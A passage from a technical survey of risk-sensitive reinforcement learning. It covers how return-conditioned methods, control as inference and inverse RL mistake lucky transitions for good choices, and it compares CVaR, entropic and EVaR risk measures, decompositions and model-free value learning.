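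2. Compute the average return of each group.
3. Train a model to predict actions from the state and the group's average return, and then request a high average.

In the gambling task, a group might contain all the episodes with the same gamble, both lucky and unlucky. Its average return of −2.5 would show that the gamble is a bad choice.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on Connect Four and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of not placing pieces in the rightmost column, and part of the log came from a policy that always played there. In the puzzle, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it makes a 128 tile. The comparison includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that learns deliberately low value estimates. The table lists each method's best average return over three training runs. The highest possible average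 is 1 in every task.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for return conditioning may be 0.8, but the text of the paper gives it as at most 0.2, which is equivalent to winning 60% of games. ESPER scores highest either way, but return conditioning beats CQL only if 0.8 is correct. In the game 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million frames than with 5% of them, which fits the theory that its error isn't due to a lack of data.

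Paster and colleagues also trained ESPER on the gambling task with several different settings. The agent performed worse when the groups still helped the third network predict the next state, which is consistent with the theorem. They warn that this kind of adversarial training can be sensitive to its settings, and that ESPER may fail if the environment is too difficult for the third network to model.

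Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't account for luck in the rewards. ESPER can also confuse two behaviors that have the same average return. If passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are equally good, an agent asked for their shared average can't tell which side to choose, and it may mix the two.

Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the requested return with a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. The code may contain information about the agent's future actions, but not about its luck. Formally, if h_t is the history up to and including the current state, the code has to satisfy

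$$I(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

I is the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If it is zero, the code adds nothing to what the history and the action already reveal about the reward and the next state. In practice, the method penalises violations instead of ruling them out.

Before an episode, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and follows the policy for the best one. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's average return will equal its estimate if the constraints hold exactly and training is perfect. Return conditioning lacks this property, since an agent conditioned on a return of 100 can average 1.

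In a test based on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, return conditioning chose between the two actions at random, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score. Yang and colleagues also tested random transitions in FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent may slip sideways on the ice. When the logged policy took random actions 30% of the time, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer performed about equally well. A near-expert log like this contains few bad actions that happened to succeed, so there are fewer lucky outcomes to mistake for the results of good actions. When the logged policy took random actions 70% of the time, Decision Transformer had little advantage over imitating the log, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

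### Noise and stitching

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound covers a single round of training on a fixed log. Some methods train repeatedly, collecting new episodes with the latest policy before each round. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study these methods in environments with finitely many states, assuming unlimited data.

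They show that the policy becomes nearly optimal if the transitions are close enough to deterministic. For the basic method, their results for repeating it indefinitely cover only special cases, such as tasks with a unique optimal policy. Their results for a version that mixes some random actions into each new policy don't have this restriction. These findings support using return conditioning on tasks with very little noise. They also give an example from a noisier environment where an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the agent's success rate jump, so a good result in one noisy environment may not carry over to a very similar one.

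Ordinary return conditioning also generally can't combine the good start of one logged episode with the good ending of another, which researchers call stitching. This is because it requests returns that whole episodes achieved. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by having the agent request, at every step, the highest return that any logged episode achieved from the current state onward.

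Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version of this method finds the best policy that the log covers when transitions are deterministic. The basic version scored a combined 602 on nine simulated robot datasets, compared with 524 for RvS with the best of three fixed requests.

When transitions are random, however, the highest return from a state may be due to luck. In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent would request a return of 100 and take the long shot. A practical version of the method estimates a high quantile of the returns instead of the maximum, but whether this helps depends on how rare the lucky outcome is. If both actions appear equally often in the log, 0.5% of its episodes have a return of 100. The 99% quantile is then 10, so the agent correctly chooses the sure reward, but the 99.9% quantile is 100, so an agent using that quantile takes the long shot.

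Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can be arbitrarily bad in random environments and describe this as an open problem for return conditioning. Dichotomy of Control accounts for luck, but it can't combine parts of different trajectories (stitching), the main strength of Liu and colleagues' method.

### Control as inference

Control as inference also conditions on success, but within a model of the task instead of a log. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a binary variable O_t to each step t, which indicates whether the step was "optimal" and equals 1 with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. (Rewards must be at most 0, which one can ensure by subtracting a constant.) The planner conditions on every step being optimal and computes which actions the agent probably took.

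To do this, it works backward from the end. The chance that all steps from t onward are optimal, given a state and an action, is

$$P(O_{t:T}=1\mid s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,P(O_{t+1:T}=1\mid s')$$

Write Q(s,a) for the logarithm of the left-hand side and V(s′) for the logarithm of the last factor. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

This is the entropic Bellman equation with β = 1, so exact inference makes the agent risk-seeking even though nobody chose a risk measure. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)), up to a constant, which is a soft maximum over actions. With deterministic transitions, the log-expectation equals V(s′), and the risk-seeking disappears.

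In the earlier bridge example, the rest of the trip takes 2 units if the bridge is open and 12 if it is closed, with equal chance. We now add another road that always takes 5. The bridge averages −7 and the other road −5, so a driver who cares about the average should take the other road. Exact inference assigns the bridge a value of log(½e⁻² + ½e⁻¹²), or about −2.7, and chooses it with probability 0.91.

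Levine explains this by saying that the agent acts as if it had some control over the transitions, but must pay for changing them. A standard identity makes the trade explicit:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Here q can be any distribution over next states, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q is from the real distribution p. The best q is the tilted distribution, which in the bridge example gives a 99.995% chance that the bridge is open. Its divergence from p is about 0.69, so the driver plans as if adding 0.69 to a 2-unit trip would keep the bridge open.

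Making the agent less random doesn't solve the problem. Levine describes dividing the rewards by a temperature. Lowering the temperature brings the policy closer to the ordinary optimum if transitions are deterministic, but if they are random, lowering it under exact inference is equivalent to raising β, which makes the agent more risk-seeking.

The solution is to stop the inference from changing the transitions. Levine looks for the distribution over trajectories τ that is closest to the conditioned one, but requires it to have the form

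$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Only the policy π can vary. The real transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel when one computes the divergence between the two. What remains is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

which is the average return plus a bonus for the randomness, or entropy, of the policy. The equation for an action's value becomes

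$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The log-expectation is now an ordinary average, while the soft maximum over actions stays. This makes sense because the agent chooses its actions but not the next state. The bridge is now worth −7, and the driver takes it with probability 0.12 instead of 0.91. Widely used methods such as soft actor-critic maximise this kind of objective, so their entropy bonus doesn't make them risk-seeking about transitions.

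### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains a set of demonstrations. In the maximum-entropy version from 2008, a demonstrator follows trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, point out that this treats the demonstrator as having enough control to make any rewarding trajectory likely. In a random environment, a demonstrator can't choose which of an action's possible outcomes occurs.

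Here the error leads to wrong conclusions about what the demonstrator wants. Suppose a driver who simply wants short trips always chooses the road that takes 5 units. A model that uses exact inference would predict that such a driver takes the bridge 91% of the time. The algorithm therefore has to explain the driver's behavior by a preference the driver doesn't have, such as a dislike of bridges.

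Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method (2010) fixes this by measuring only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knew at the time:

$$\sum_t H\big(a_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\big)$$

The method searches for the policy with the highest causal entropy that still matches the demonstrations. Each action can depend on earlier states and actions but not on later states, so the luck that followed a choice can't be used to explain it. The resulting policy satisfies the same equations as Levine's version with fixed transitions, which use an ordinary average over next states.

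Freire and colleagues designed a small test called RiskyPath to detect this error. The agent can take a safe two-step route to a goal with a reward of 1, or try a shortcut that is equally likely to lead straight to the goal or to a state with a reward of −100. The safe route has a much higher average return, but a lucky shortcut has the highest return because the agent arrives a step earlier.

Suppose arriving earlier adds one unit of reward. With an even chance of reaching the goal, the shortcut's value under exact inference is log(½e¹) = 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 higher than the safe route's. The −100 reward for the bad outcome has almost no effect because exp(−100) is almost zero, so making it ten times worse wouldn't change which route has the higher value.

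The algorithms learned from an expert that always maximised the average return. Over 15 training runs, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning performed poorly and the causal-entropy version performed well. The other algorithms didn't have this problem, because they use single states and actions instead of whole trajectories. RiskyPath is a good test of this error because its random outcome is a transition, and the two inverse methods differ mainly in how they treat transitions. But it can't show whether an agent is risk-averse, because a risk-neutral agent would also take the safe route.

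### Why these repairs don't make an agent cautious

ESPER, Dichotomy of Control, fixed transitions and causal entropy all stop agents from counting on luck, but they only restore good average performance. In the earlier choice between three arms, a method corrected in one of these ways would take the arm that pays 4 or 0, which has the highest average, while a risk-averse agent with β = −1 takes the arm that always pays 1.

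Some of the repairs could support risk aversion, though. Yang and colleagues prove for Dichotomy of Control that, under the same ideal conditions, the logged episodes with a given code have the same distribution of trajectories as the policy for that code. Those episodes can therefore be used to estimate the spread of the policy's returns as well as the average. One could then rank the codes by CVaR or by an entropic value with negative β instead of by the mean. The agent would still be limited to kinds of behavior that appear in the log, and it would need many episodes of each kind to estimate the risk. With 1,000 episodes for a code, CVaR over the worst 5% would be estimated from only 50 of them.

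## Choosing a risk measure for a task with random transitions

An agent that no longer relies on lucky transitions earns a good average return, but its designer still has to decide how cautious it should be. When an episode has several steps, this means choosing both a risk measure and where to apply it. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk applies it at every step, to the value of what follows. With CVaR, static and nested risk can recommend different actions. Also, a plan that is optimal under static CVaR at the start of an episode can stop being optimal when static CVaR is applied again partway through.

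### A plan that the agent later rejects

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. It then chooses between a guaranteed 2 and a gamble that gives 5 or 0 with equal probability. The table lists the static CVaR of each plan, calculated before the first reward.

| Plan for the second step | Possible returns | CVaR, worst half | CVaR, worst three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
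| Always take the certain 2 | 2, 12 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Always gamble | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Gamble after 0, take 2 after 10 | 0, 5, 12 | 2.5 | 5.67 |
| Take 2 after 0, gamble after 10 | 2, 10, 15 | 2 | 4.67 |

The worst half of episodes are those that begin with a 0. Gambling in those episodes gives an average of 2.5, while the certain payment gives 2, so the best plan at the start is to gamble after a 0. But once the agent has received the 0, CVaR is computed over the worst half of the outcomes that remain. The gamble's CVaR is now 0 and the certain payment's is 2, so the certain payment is better under the same measure. This reversal is called time inconsistency. An agent that recomputes its plan at every step would forecast 2.5 at the start, then switch to the certain payment and get 2.

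Transitions are deterministic in this example, since both first payments lead to the same choice. Time inconsistency therefore doesn't need transition noise.

The agent may also have to remember its past reward. At 75%, the best plan is to gamble after a 0 and take the certain 2 after a 10. A policy that sees only the current state can't tell the two cases apart and scores at most 5.33 instead of 5.67. (At 50%, always gambling is as good as any other plan, so memory doesn't help.)

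Defourny and colleagues question whether an agent's choice should depend on events that can no longer happen. After receiving 0, the agent gambles only because it might have received 10. But a user who runs 1,000 episodes and cares about the worst 500 is better off with the gamble. Static CVaR suits that user, provided the agent sticks to its original plan.

### What nested risk gives up

Nested CVaR is computed backward. At the second step, the certain 2 beats the gamble, whose CVaR is 0. The first payment then leads to a total of 12 or 2, and the worst half of that is 2. The agent plans to take the certain 2, and that choice is still best when it reaches the second step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) lists the main advantages of nested risk as this consistency and a best policy that doesn't need to remember past rewards. However,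 the measure compounds the risk of bad outcomes at every step, which can make the agent much more conservative, and its value is harder to interpret.

Always gambling, for instance, gives returns of 0, 5, 10 and 15 with equal probability. Its static CVaR at 50% is 2.5, but its nested CVaR is 0 because it takes the worst half of the worst half. If a single draw determined which of the four returns the agent got, nested CVaR would also be 2.5. Nested CVaR therefore depends on when the agent learns the random outcomes, so a list of returns isn't enough to compute it.

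The effect grows with the number of steps. For ten independent payments of +1 or −1, static CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is about −2.5, but nested CVaR is −10, the worst possible return. If one coin flip determines all ten payments, both measures give −10. Nested CVaR thus gives the same score to two tasks with very different risks.

Without discounting, nested CVaR may not be finite. The spider that always jumps from a distance of one has an even chance of ending the hunt at each step. Over the worst half of hunts, it takes three steps on average, so static CVaR is −3. Nested CVaR counts only the worst half of outcomes at each step. The fly escapes in all of them, so the hunt never ends and the value falls without limit. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) calls nested CVaR an inaccurate approximation of static CVaR.

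Step-by-step requirements don't always lower the mean return much, though. Defourny and colleagues' agent must get a positive return at least half the time. Having to meet that requirement separately in each state lowers its mean return by 0.2. If the agent may randomise its choices, the mean falls by only 0.03, from 1.32 to 1.29.

### Why the entropic value is consistent

The entropic value avoids the conflict because past rewards only multiply exp(βG) by a constant. In the example with two payments, the gamble has a higher entropic value than the certain 2 when β is above about −0.16 and a lower one when β is below that, both before and after the first payment.

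Without discounting, applying the entropic value at every step gives the same result as applying it once to the total return. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, describe it as the only risk measure that has this property and also depends only on the distribution of the return. The mean is included as its limit as β approaches zero. A user can therefore plan step by step and still interpret the result as the risk of the total return.

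One drawback is that the entropic value depends on the scale of the rewards. At β = −0.1, the agent prefers an even chance of 5 or 0 to a certain 2. If the designer expresses the same amounts in units a tenth as large, an agent with the same β prefers a certain 20 to an even chance of 50 or 0. Keeping the original preference requires dividing β by 10, while CVaR needs no adjustment. Training code that rescales rewards without rescaling β therefore changes how cautious the agent is.

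β is also hard to choose. A user who sets CVaR to 10% knows that the score covers the worst tenth of episodes, but β has no such interpretation. To set β, one could ask the user which sure amount is as good as a given gamble. Someone who is indifferent between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0 has a β of about −0.16. But a β that fits small gambles may be absurd for large ones. The same β implies that this person would accept a sure loss of about 96 to avoid an even chance of losing 100, which few people would.

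Discounting causes a further problem by making static and nested entropic values differ. Take an even gamble between 4 and 0 that pays out one step from now, with γ = ½ and β = −1. The static measure first discounts the prize to 2 and gives 0.57. The nested measure first computes the gamble's entropic value, 0.675, and then halves it to 0.34. The nested measure keeps the same β at every step, so the best policy doesn't change over time, but its value is no longer the certainty equivalent of the discounted return. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies how to learn from a fixed log under this nested measure.

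### Dropping the discount

Su and colleagues instead drop the discount and use the total reward. They assume that every policy eventually ends the episode, and prove that a stationary policy can then achieve the best entropic value, if that value is finite. A stationary policy's rule for choosing actions in each state doesn't change over time. Earlier results required all rewards to have the same sign, but their result allows both positive and negative rewards. The table shows which kind of policy each measure may need in tasks without a fixed time limit.

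| Measure | Discounted return | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | One rule per state | One rule per state |
| Entropic value | Rule may change with time | One rule per state |
| Nested CVaR | One rule per state | One rule per state |
| Static CVaR | May depend on history | May depend on history |

Many designers use discounting to represent a chance that the task will stop, which preserves the mean but not the risk. With γ = ½, a reward of −1 per step always totals −2, so there is no risk. The spider's hunt also gives −1 per step, but it stops with probability ½ after each one. Its mean is also −2, but its entropic value at β = −0.5 is −3.1. Su and colleagues show that the gap between discounting and random stopping can be arbitrarily large, so the model of a task that may really stop should include stopping as a random transition.

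They also offer a way to avoid choosing β. The entropic value at risk (EVaR) takes a risk level α, like CVaR, and searches over β:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G)=\sup_{\beta<0}\Big\{\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]-\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big\}$$

A planner can find the best entropic policy for each of many values of β, then keep the policy with the highest score. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, and it scales with the rewards. For the spider at 50%, EVaR is about −4.4, static CVaR is −3, and nested CVaR has no finite value. In the example with two payments, the plan that gambles only after a 0 has an EVaR of about 1.5 at 50%, so the certain 2 is better under this measure.

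EVaR is more cautious than CVaR here, but it gives the user a meaningful α and doesn't require the agent to remember past rewards. The agent has to keep the β it chose at the start, because searching again halfway through an episode might produce a different β and change its plan. Su's 2025 dissertation adds necessary and sufficient conditions for the entropic Bellman update to be a contraction, meaning each update brings any two value estimates closer together. It also gives learning algorithms for both measures that provably converge without a transition model.

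### Adding the reward so far to the state

A user who wants static CVaR itself can still plan step by step if the state includes the reward so far. The method uses the form of CVaR with a threshold η and works as follows for an undiscounted task:

1. Pick a value of η.
2. Add the running total y to the state, and replace all rewards with a single final reward of −max(η − y, 0), the amount by which the total falls short of η.
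3. Find the policy with the highest mean final reward, using any ordinary planning method.
4. Divide that mean by α and add η. Repeat for other values of η and keep the policy with the highest result.

In the example with two payments, the best threshold at 75% is 12. After a first payment of 10, the certain 2 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 1, so the agent takes the certain payment. After a first payment of 0, the certain 2 leaves a shortfall of 10 and the gamble leaves an average of 9.5, so the agent gambles. The mean shortfall over all episodes is 4.75, and the value in the table is 12 − 4.75/0.75 ≈ 5.67.

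This also explains the time inconsistency. The agent keeps its original threshold of 12 throughout the episode, but an agent that recalculated CVaR after the first payment would choose a new threshold.

The method works because the search over thresholds and the search over policies are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. But it needs a larger state space. Ten rewards of +1 or −1 produce at most 11 different totals at any step, but rewards with many decimal places can produce a new total on nearly every path. The planner then has to round the totals or approximate the values. It also has to repeat the work for each α.

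### A decomposition that can choose the wrong action

To avoid tracking an unbounded total, many researchers have tracked a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Their methods rely on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. If the next state is s with probability p_s, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(G\mid s),\qquad \alpha\zeta_s\le p_s$$

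Here ζ_s is the share of the worst episodes that pass through s, and the shares add up to 1. The new risk level αζ_s/p_s is the fraction of outcomes from s that belong to the overall bad tail. The formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues adapted it to find the best policy by choosing the best action for each state and risk level before minimising over the shares.

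*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this adaptation is wrong, however finely one divides the risk levels. The true problem is to choose a policy and then find the worst shares for it. The adapted method swaps the maximum and the minimum, so the action can change in response to the shares, which can raise the reported value but never lower it.

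In the main counterexample, the agent starts in state A or B with equal probability, and α is 0.5. B gives a reward of 10. In A, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. If it chooses the certain reward, the worst half of episodes all come from A, and CVaR is 0. If it gambles, 40% of the worst half come from A, and CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the adapted method returns 4. It assumes that 60% of the worst half come from A, where both actions then have a CVaR of 0, and calculates 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, but neither action produces this mix of episodes.

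Another example from Hau and colleagues shows that the method can also pick a bad action. B now yields 200, and A has three actions. The payoffs used here for the bold gamble reproduce the values they report for it.

| Action in A | Payoff in A | True CVaR from the start, worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate gamble | −100 or 400 with equal chance | 50 |
| Bold gamble | −600 with probability ¼, otherwise 600 | 0 |

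The moderate gamble is best, but the method selects the safe action or the bold gamble and returns a value of 100. Hau and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Several later methods relied on the same step, and others applied it to problems such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to risk levels that contradict each other. In this example, the method's policy takes the safe action in A if the risk level there is at most 0.5 and the bold gamble if it is higher. The calculation assumes that the worst half of episodes comes equally from A and B, which makes the level in A 0.5 and leads to the safe action. But if the agent takes the safe action, A always pays 0 and B always pays 200, so all the worst episodes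 come from A. The level in A should then be 1, and at that level the policy would take the bold gamble.

Godbout and Durand also prove that no single policy based on the state and risk level can be optimal for every starting α. In the same example, the best action is the safe one at α = 0.25, the moderate gamble at 0.5 and the bold gamble at 0.75. All three starting values lead to a risk level of 0.5 in state A, where the policy can pick only one action. The approach was attractive mainly because it promised to train one policy for all levels of caution, and this result rules that out.

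A policy for one chosen α may still work. Godbout and Durand give an example that picks the moderate gamble when the risk level is 0.5 or above, and the decomposition correctly values this policy at 50. They recommend training for a specific α. Until someone finds a reliable way to do this with risk levels, adding the accumulated reward to the state is safer because the error doesn't affect that method.

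The problem also depends on the risk measure. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for a quantile of the return, because the formula for a quantile maximises over risk levels instead of minimising.

### Mean-variance planning is hard

Adding the accumulated reward to the state also helps with mean-variance objectives, but doesn't make them easy to optimize. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example where an agent can end the episode with a return of 0 or continue. If it continues, it receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the variance of the return must be zero. An agent that can't remember the first reward has to end the episode immediately, so its mean return is 0. An agent that remembers it can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after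 a 1, so its return is always 1.

The agent thus turns down a free payment after good luck. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that after unexpectedly large rewards, a mean-variance agent may even seek losses to keep the variance small. A manufacturer that wants identical parts might accept this behavior, but most users who want to avoid bad outcomes would not.

Choosing actions at random can also help. If one action always pays 0 and another has a payoff with mean 1 and variance 1, a variance limit of ½ rules out always taking the second action. Taking it with probability ¼ gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44.

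Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean return while keeping the variance within a given limit. Their proof needs only one random transition. With probability ½, the episode ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and chooses whether to add or subtract each one. The variance is zero only if this total is also 0, so to get zero variance the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, such as 3 + 5 and 8. No known algorithm can do this efficiently for every long list.

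If the rewards are small whole numbers, mean-variance optimization becomes manageable for agents that track their accumulated reward, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the rewards. For agents that see only the state and the time, the problem stays NP-hard even with small rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem for accumulated rewards as having no efficient approach.

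### How many episodes a risk estimate needs

Whichever measure a designer chooses, someone has to check the finished policy. An estimate of CVaR at 10% from 20 episodes is the average of the two worst returns, so one unlucky episode can change it a lot. The estimate also tends to be too optimistic, because it uses the threshold most favorable for the sampled episodes. If returns follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the estimate is on average 1.64σ below the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.75σ below it.

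The threshold form of CVaR also shows how many episodes a given precision needs. The estimate is η minus 1/α times the average shortfall, and small errors in η barely matter because η is already at its best value. For a 95% margin of error of ±ε, the number of episodes is therefore roughly

$$n\approx\Big(\frac{1.96}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}\Big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big)$$

The table applies this to normally distributed returns and adds the corresponding approximation for the entropic value.

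| Measure | Episodes for ±0.25σ | Episodes for ±0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 380 |
| CVaR, worst half | 80 | 520 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 230 | 1,400 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 370 | 2,300 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1,300 | 8,100 |
| Entropic value, β = −1/σ | 110 | 660 |
| Entropic value, β = −2/σ | 820 | 5,100 |

The entropic value isn't necessarily easier to estimate than CVaR. The estimate uses every episode, but a strongly negative β gives nearly all the weight to a few bad ones.

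Estimating CVaR takes far more data when disasters are rare. Suppose a policy returns −100 in 1% of episodes and 0 otherwise, so that its CVaR at 10% is −10. A test of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains one, the estimate is −50. Estimating this CVaR to within ±1 takes about 38,000 episodes. The table lists only 1,400 for that precision, which is about a tenth of the return's standard deviation.

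Comparing two policies takes about twice as many episodes per policy as evaluating one to the same precision, if the episodes are independent and the policies' returns vary by similar amounts. Testing both policies on the same random numbers, as PEGASUS does, can reduce the number of episodes needed when they affect both policies in similar ways.

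## Learning risk-sensitive values without a transition model

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the log-expectation in the entropic Bellman equation exactly. A model-free agent learns values directly from experience without estimating those probabilities, and it observes only one of the possible next states each time it acts. These samples are enough to learn an average return, but the obvious way to learn an entropic value from them loses the risk correction without any sign of an error.

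### The one-sample trap

Each time ordinary Q-learning observes a next state s′, it moves its estimate a little towards a target, r + V(s′). Some targets are too high and others too low, but they average out to the correct expected return. To learn an entropic value instead, it seems natural to apply the log-expectation to the one next state the agent saw:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log e^{\beta V(s')}=V(s')$$

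The logarithm cancels the exponential, and β disappears. The target is now the same as a risk-neutral agent's, so regression on it learns the mean.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. At β = −1, the action's true value is −log(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.69. Regression on the sampled targets gives their mean, 5, so the agent would choose this action over a guaranteed 3.

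If transitions are deterministic, only one next state is possible and the target is exact, so a deterministic benchmark can't reveal the fault. A test with noisy rewards would reveal it, because the same cancellation removes the correction for reward noise. But if the designer has already added the Gaussian correction βσ²/2 to the rewards, the agent will pass that test and still ignore transition noise. The 0-or-10 example takes a few lines of code and is a good check, since an implementation that returns 5 has this fault.

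An agent that can draw several next states from the same state and action can average exp(βV(s′)) over them before taking the logarithm. The table lists the resulting average target at β = −1 for a next state whose value is either 0 or 10.

| Next states per target | 0 with probability ½ | 0 with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 6.4 |
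| True value | 0.69 | 4.6 |

Larger batches help quickly when both outcomes are common, but when the bad outcome is rare, most batches of ten don't contain it and the target stays close to the mean. Drawing batches also requires a simulator that can return to the same state.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) changes the risk measure instead. Its mini-batch measures define the risk of a step as the average risk of a random batch of N next states, so the risk of one sampled batch is an unbiased estimate. With N = 2, the 2.8 in the table would be the correct value. The paper's bound on regret contains the factor N^(H−1) for episodes of H steps. With ten steps, this factor is 512 for batches of two and a billion for batches of ten, so larger batches bring the measure closer to the original one but make the guarantee much weaker.

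Some methods are knowingly designed with this bias. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses one next state per target but computes the expectation over the agent's own next actions exactly. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as aiming for a good policy rather than correct values. The method's policies held up better than risk-neutral ones when conditions changed after training. But its targets penalise only the randomness of the agent's actions, so this robustness probably doesn't come from a learned correction for random transitions.

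### Learning the exponential

The trap disappears if the agent averages first and takes the logarithm afterward. It can do this by learning Z = exp(βQ) instead of Q. Exponentiating both sides of the entropic Bellman equation gives

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}Z(s')\big]$$

This is an ordinary expectation, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the 0-or-10 example, the targets are 1 and 0.00005, which average about 0.5 and give a value of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Because the reward is inside the expectation, the equation also covers random rewards, including penalties that depend on the next state, such as the can-collecting robot's. When β is negative, a lower Z means a higher value, so the agent picks the action with the smallest Z.

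Z can be too large to store or too small to learn from. At β = 1, a return of 100 gives a Z of about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which exceeds the largest number in the usual 32-bit format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At β = −1, the same return gives a Z of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the differences between good states are too small for a network to learn. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to predict Z on CartPole with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The estimates and gradients were almost zero with negative β and orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary method with positive β. The agent learned an optimal policy at only one of the four settings. CartPole is deterministic, so these failures were purely numerical.

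Squared error on Z also weights states unevenly. For a small error δ in Q, the squared error on Z is roughly proportional to e^(2βQ)δ². At β = −0.5, a state worth 20 gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of a state worth 10. Adding a constant to every return changes how well the network learns, even though it doesn't change any preference between gambles.

### Comparing before exponentiating

An agent can avoid this dependence on the level of the values by subtracting its current estimate V from the target T = r + V(s′) before exponentiating:

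$$V\leftarrow V+\frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big(e^{\beta(T-V)}-1\Big)$$

Here η is the step size. The updates average to zero when E[exp(β(T − V))] = 1, which is true exactly when V is the entropic value. In the 0-or-10 example, an estimate of 0.69 falls by η after a bad outcome and rises by η after a good one.

Shen and colleagues obtained a general rule of this type by applying a utility function to the prediction error. Their convergence proof needs the function's slope to stay within fixed limits, so they truncate the exponential. Truncation also helps with large errors. Without it, at β = −1, an estimate of 5 rises by about η after a target of 10 but falls by 147η after a target of 0.

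Udovichenko and colleagues turn the rule into a loss for neural networks:

$$L=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta(T-V)}-\beta(T-V)-1\Big]$$

The entropic value minimises this loss, which is close to ordinary squared error when errors are small. The paper compares the loss with squared error on Z and with an earlier "softplus" loss, which is correct only if the target is Gaussian.

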